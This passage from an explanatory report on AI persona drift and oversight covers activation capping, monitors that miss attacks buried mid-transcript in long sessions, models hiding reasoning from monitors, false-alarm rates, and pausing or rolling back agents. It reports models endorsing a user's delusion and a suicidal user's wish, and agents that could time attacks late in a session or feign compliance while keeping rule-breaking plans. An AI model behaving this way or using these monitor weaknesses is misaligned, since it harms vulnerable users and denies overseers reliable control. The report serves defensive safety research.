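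The text of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. A run of practical questions can therefore bring the reading back to normal. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical requests. It returned to the assistant range after some requests for ordinary explanations, and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the attempts. A monitor that checks only the latest value would miss the earlier drift, so it should also record the lowest value in the session.

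The same axis allows the developer to limit drift as well as measure it. Activation capping sets a floor under the reading. If h is the vector of internal activity at one layer of the network, v the axis scaled to length one, and τ the floor, the software replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5 and the current reading h·v is 2, the cap adds 3v to h, which raises the reading to 5. If the reading is already 7, nothing changes. The researchers applied the cap at 8 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. When prompts gave the model a harmful character to play, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability, including mathematics and emotional intelligence.

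That result is promising, but it comes from deliberate attacks, not long conversations. The researchers also chose the best setting by its scores on these tests, so new prompts might show a smaller gain. The evidence about long conversations comes from a few case studies. In one, Qwen came to support a user's growing delusion about having awakened the AI, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap in place, Qwen responded more cautiously and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama with the cap treated a distressed user's suicidal statements as serious, whereas without the cap it had endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

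None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning. Ding and colleagues tried steering a model's activity along one direction but couldn't reproduce the changes in manner that their probes had found. Internal and behavioural measures may therefore detect different kinds of drift, and a normal reading on one is weak evidence about the other.

Another option is to train a monitor directly on changes in behaviour. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) runs an agent with and without a planted hint or malicious instruction, and labels the cases where the planted text changed the agent's answer. It then trains small additions to the network, active only after the interaction, to predict those labels. The same design could replace the planted text with a long history and use a fresh session as the control.

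### Monitors that get worse with length

Language models used as monitors can miss more dangerous actions when the transcripts they read are long. In *Classifier Context Rot*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Martin and Roger (2026) added 800,000 tokens of harmless work to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent maliciously disables a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, acting as monitors, missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. The monitors' instructions resembled those Anthropic uses for its own offline monitoring.

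Attacks in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to catch. With 500,000 tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended reasoning detected only 5% of attacks, although Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. Martin and Roger point out that an agent that isn't skilled enough to fool a monitor could wait until late in a session to attack. They tested only attacks confined to a short stretch, and attacks spread over a whole run could be even harder to detect.

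Running the monitor at several points helps because a dangerous action is then near the end of at least one transcript it reads. Reminders inserted after each tool call helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones surrounded by harmless work. Training GPT-4.1 on examples improved its detection of similar planted attacks but didn't clearly help on the firewall cases.

Some monitors still have this weakness when they are given a second run. Xu gave seven models both runs and the comparison rule, then varied the session from 2 to 64 turns. Five held steady or improved. The other two lost up to 39 points of balanced accuracy, a drop that would take a near-perfect monitor most of the way to guessing. The average across the seven declined smoothly, but no single model followed that pattern, so developers have to test their own monitor at the session lengths they expect.

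A monitor that catches a smaller share of violations later in a run can also hide drift in the model. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of early steps and 2% of late ones, while the monitor catches 80% of early violations and 40% of late ones. The monitor will flag 0.8% of steps in both halves of the run, even though the true rate doubled. To correct for this, the developer can plant known violations at different points in the run and measure how many the monitor catches. AISI checked the monitor it uses to detect cheating against examples that people had identified by hand, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

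The material that monitors read is also becoming less informative. In AISI's December 2026 report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misconduct are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. They also more often evade monitors that see only their actions than older models did. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign of the trend reversing on its own. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that OpenAI is investigating internal measurements as one alternative to relying on visible reasoning alone.

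### False alarms and privacy

Serious misconduct is rare, so most alarms will be false even when the monitor is good. Martin and Roger kept false alarms below 2% of clean transcripts. Suppose a monitor flags 2% of clean sessions and 90% of dangerous ones, and one session in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 sessions it will raise 90 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so about 4% of its alarms will be correct.

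Checking a run more often makes a false alarm more likely. A monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate that checked a clean run at 20 points would flag it at least once 33% of the time if its errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because the checks cover much of the same text.

A monitor's accuracy also depends on what it compares. When Xu's monitors reacted to any difference between two runs, they flagged 75.7% of clean cases. Comparing only the item the customer had asked for cut this to 0.9%, but the monitors then missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. A developer checking for drift faces a similar choice between a few specific questions, which may miss the change that matters, and a broad comparison, which reacts to every change of wording.

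Monitoring also means that software, and sometimes people, read private conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature in which automated systems and trained reviewers decide whether to notify someone the user has nominated. Adults choose whether to enrol. Drift probes raise the same concern, because the copy contains everything in the original session. Ding and colleagues obtained written consent for each donation, removed identifying details with software, and checked the results again before release.

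A developer can reduce the intrusion by storing the probe's score for each turn instead of the conversation, since the score reveals less than the text. But a score that tracks emotional distress is still sensitive information about a person, and without the text, nobody can check whether an alarm was right.

### Responding to an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on how reliable the alarm is and how much harm the response could prevent. If 4% of alarms are real, pausing after every one is worthwhile only when the harm prevented in a real case is more than about 25 times the harm an interruption does. Pausing is clearly justified when the alarm is that an agent is about to delete a database, but not when it is that the agent has become wordy.

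For mild drift, the developer can add a reminder instead of stopping the run. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared five ways of adding reminders in simulated conversations where a model played a student. All of them slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Using measurements only to time a fixed reminder worked no better than repeating it on a fixed schedule. Using the measurements to adjust the reminder's content as well reduced drift the most.

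*Wink* (2026) applies the same idea to coding agents, reviewing the run when it detects misbehaviour and giving the agent guidance on how to recover. Ding and colleagues found that a single exchange of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. Repeating other instructions worked just as well on the same questions, so the exchange probably doesn't correct anything specific to drift. A reminder can also remove the symptom but not its cause. For example, an agent might resume its polite, cautious tone but keep a plan to break the rules in its notes, so the developer should probe again with different questions after the reminder.

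Pausing is the safest response to a serious alarm, as long as the agent can stop without leaving a job half done, because it gives someone time to look for the cause before anything else changes. If the history is the cause, the developer can reset the context and inspect whatever the next session will read. Compaction is a poor substitute for a reset, since it left the drift in Ding and colleagues' sessions almost unchanged.

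Rolling back keeps more of the work. The developer returns to a state saved before the problem began and continues from there, perhaps without the document or note that caused it. If the agent drifted at one point and stayed that way, the developer can find that point quickly by probing the middle saved state, then the middle of whichever half contains the change. Ten rounds are enough for about 1,000 saved states. If drift sets in almost at once, as it did for several models in *ContextEcho*, there may be little to roll back to. Rolling back also can't recall a message the agent has sent or undo a change it made to somebody else's system.

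The developer should save the history, the tool state and the exact versions of the model, system prompt and monitor before a reset or rollback erases the evidence. Evaluators can then replay the case, find out which part of the history the failure depends on, and add it to the tests for later models, as OpenAI did with the failures of its research model. Evaluators should also write several variants with different tasks and wording and keep some of them out of training. Otherwise a later model may pass because it has learned that one case.
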